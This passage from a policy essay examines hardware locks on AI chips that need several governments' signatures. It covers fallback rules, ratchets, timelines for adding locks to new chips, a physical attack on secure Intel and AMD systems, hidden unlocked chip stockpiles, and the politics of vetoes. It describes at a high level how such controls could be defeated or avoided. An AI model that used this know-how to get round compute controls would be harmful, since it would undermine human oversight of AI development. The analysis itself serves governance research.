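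Aarne and Petrie compare these permissions to a bill of rights. The permissions would protect users from censorship and keep many services running, so an approver would gain less by threatening a halt. Separate extensions might then be unnecessary.

The drawback is that nobody could reliably withdraw the permissions. If researchers found a security flaw in the fallback rules, owners would have to agree to the repair, as Petrie and Aarne (2025) note in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. A model that seemed safe when the approvers signed it might prove dangerous later, and small clusters would become more capable as training methods improved. The treaty would also have to specify who could approve safe uses, since a state that could approve its own uses could exempt itself.

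Another option is to require regular signatures only for research chips and let chips that serve the public run permanently under the fallback rules. A deadlock would then stop new development but leave customers with the models they already had. This fits the argument for consent better than a general halt does, but it gives up some control because people can use a finished model to write code and look for better training methods. A halt on research chips would achieve less as AI systems do more of the research.

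The third alternative is a ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive. Its simplest form has no expiry dates, and owners install an update only if it gives them more freedom. Aarne and Petrie imagine starting a ratchet after a serious AI incident. The first rules would ban all computing above a moderate number of FLOP, and the approvers would add exceptions as they learned what was safe.

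A ratchet protects owners from both halts and new restrictions. If the approvers disagree, the existing rules continue, so any one approver can block a loosening (a reverse veto). But the approvers can't tighten the rules, even unanimously, or force anyone to repair a flaw. Unlike a snapback, a ratchet might therefore lead a cautious government to refuse an exception that it would have accepted for a trial year.

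### Whether the chips would work

Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, but they estimated that building it into new chips would take much longer. Changing all the leading designs might take one to four years, and the older chips would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier development. If a manufacturer started in December 2026, the process would finish between about mid-2030 and late 2034. Adding devices to existing chips would be faster but probably less secure.

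Some of the technology needed for such chips has advanced. In 2025, Petrie and colleagues noted that the encryption built into AI chips didn't yet cover work spread across several chips. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts the connections among 72 AI chips in a rack, according to VentureBeat. This protects data and could help prove what the chips had run, but it doesn't make them depend on signatures from several governments.

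*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) also describes a lock that is harder to remove. It spreads thousands of small circuits across a chip, and each stops part of the chip's work unless it receives a fresh licence. Ten thousand of them would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the circuits around them. The design still exists only on paper, and it is meant mainly to stop a well-funded private group. Petrie treats a government with physical access to the chips as a harder case.

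In 2025, researchers at KU Leuven showed that someone who could reach a server's motherboard could defeat the protections in secure Intel and AMD systems without leaving a trace. Governments would have that access to chips on their own territory. The attack shows that commercial security is far from what rival states would need. It doesn't prove that Aarne and Petrie's proposed design would fail, because the Intel and AMD systems lack that design's sealed enclosure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a flaw in the chips' security features could mean replacing millions of chips.

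In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) surveys 20 ways to control AI hardware and judges that built-in off-switches still need research and development. Ansari rates joint control by several governments as speculative, because no prototype exists and nobody has settled what happens when one signatory doesn't respond. A coup or a cyberattack on a signing office could prevent a response and so stop the chips, just as a deliberate veto would.

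Other researchers are trying to avoid relying on the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic into and out of a data centre so that inspectors can check it later. These records could support an agreement based on reporting, but they wouldn't stop a computation by themselves.

### Chips outside the scheme

A lock affects only the chips that have it. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten cited data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to their owners. They expect further work could identify the owners of many of the rest, but about a million chips would still be unaccounted for. They also can't rule out hidden clusters with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Aarne and Petrie would register existing chips and refit some, but would probably exempt gaming chips.

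During a halt, these outside chips would matter far more than usual. Suppose States A and B each have five million chips with locks, and A also has 200,000 hidden chips without locks while B has 20,000. A normally has only about 4% more working chips than B, but if the locked chips stop, A has ten times as many. A state with a secret stockpile would therefore have less to fear from a deadlock and might want one.

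### Whether governments would accept the lock

Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because many states would not accept anyone having that much power over their computers. Requiring several signatures prevents one state from writing the rules alone. But if every signature is necessary, each state can also stop the others' industries by withholding its own. The United States would be giving China this power over its largest technology companies, and China would face the same threat from the United States.

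Each veto holder would also have to trust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor for every device, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. This would make it harder for either bloc to hide a backdoor, but a fault in either processor could stop the chip.

Leaving the agreement would be slow. A state could make chips without locks, but no country has a complete supply chain of its own for the most advanced ones. Meanwhile, its existing chips would depend on signatures from states still in the agreement. Like MIRI's strict exit terms, the difficulty of leaving would make the agreement more durable but could deter unsure governments from joining.

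Petrie and colleagues describe a milder arrangement, in which each state commits its own chips to a rule for a fixed period if its rival does the same. Neither state could revoke its commitment early or shut down the other's industry. Both could promise to renew the commitment well before it ended, so that a failure to renew would serve as a warning. But when the commitments ended, the chips would be free of the rule, and a government that wanted larger models would again only have to wait.
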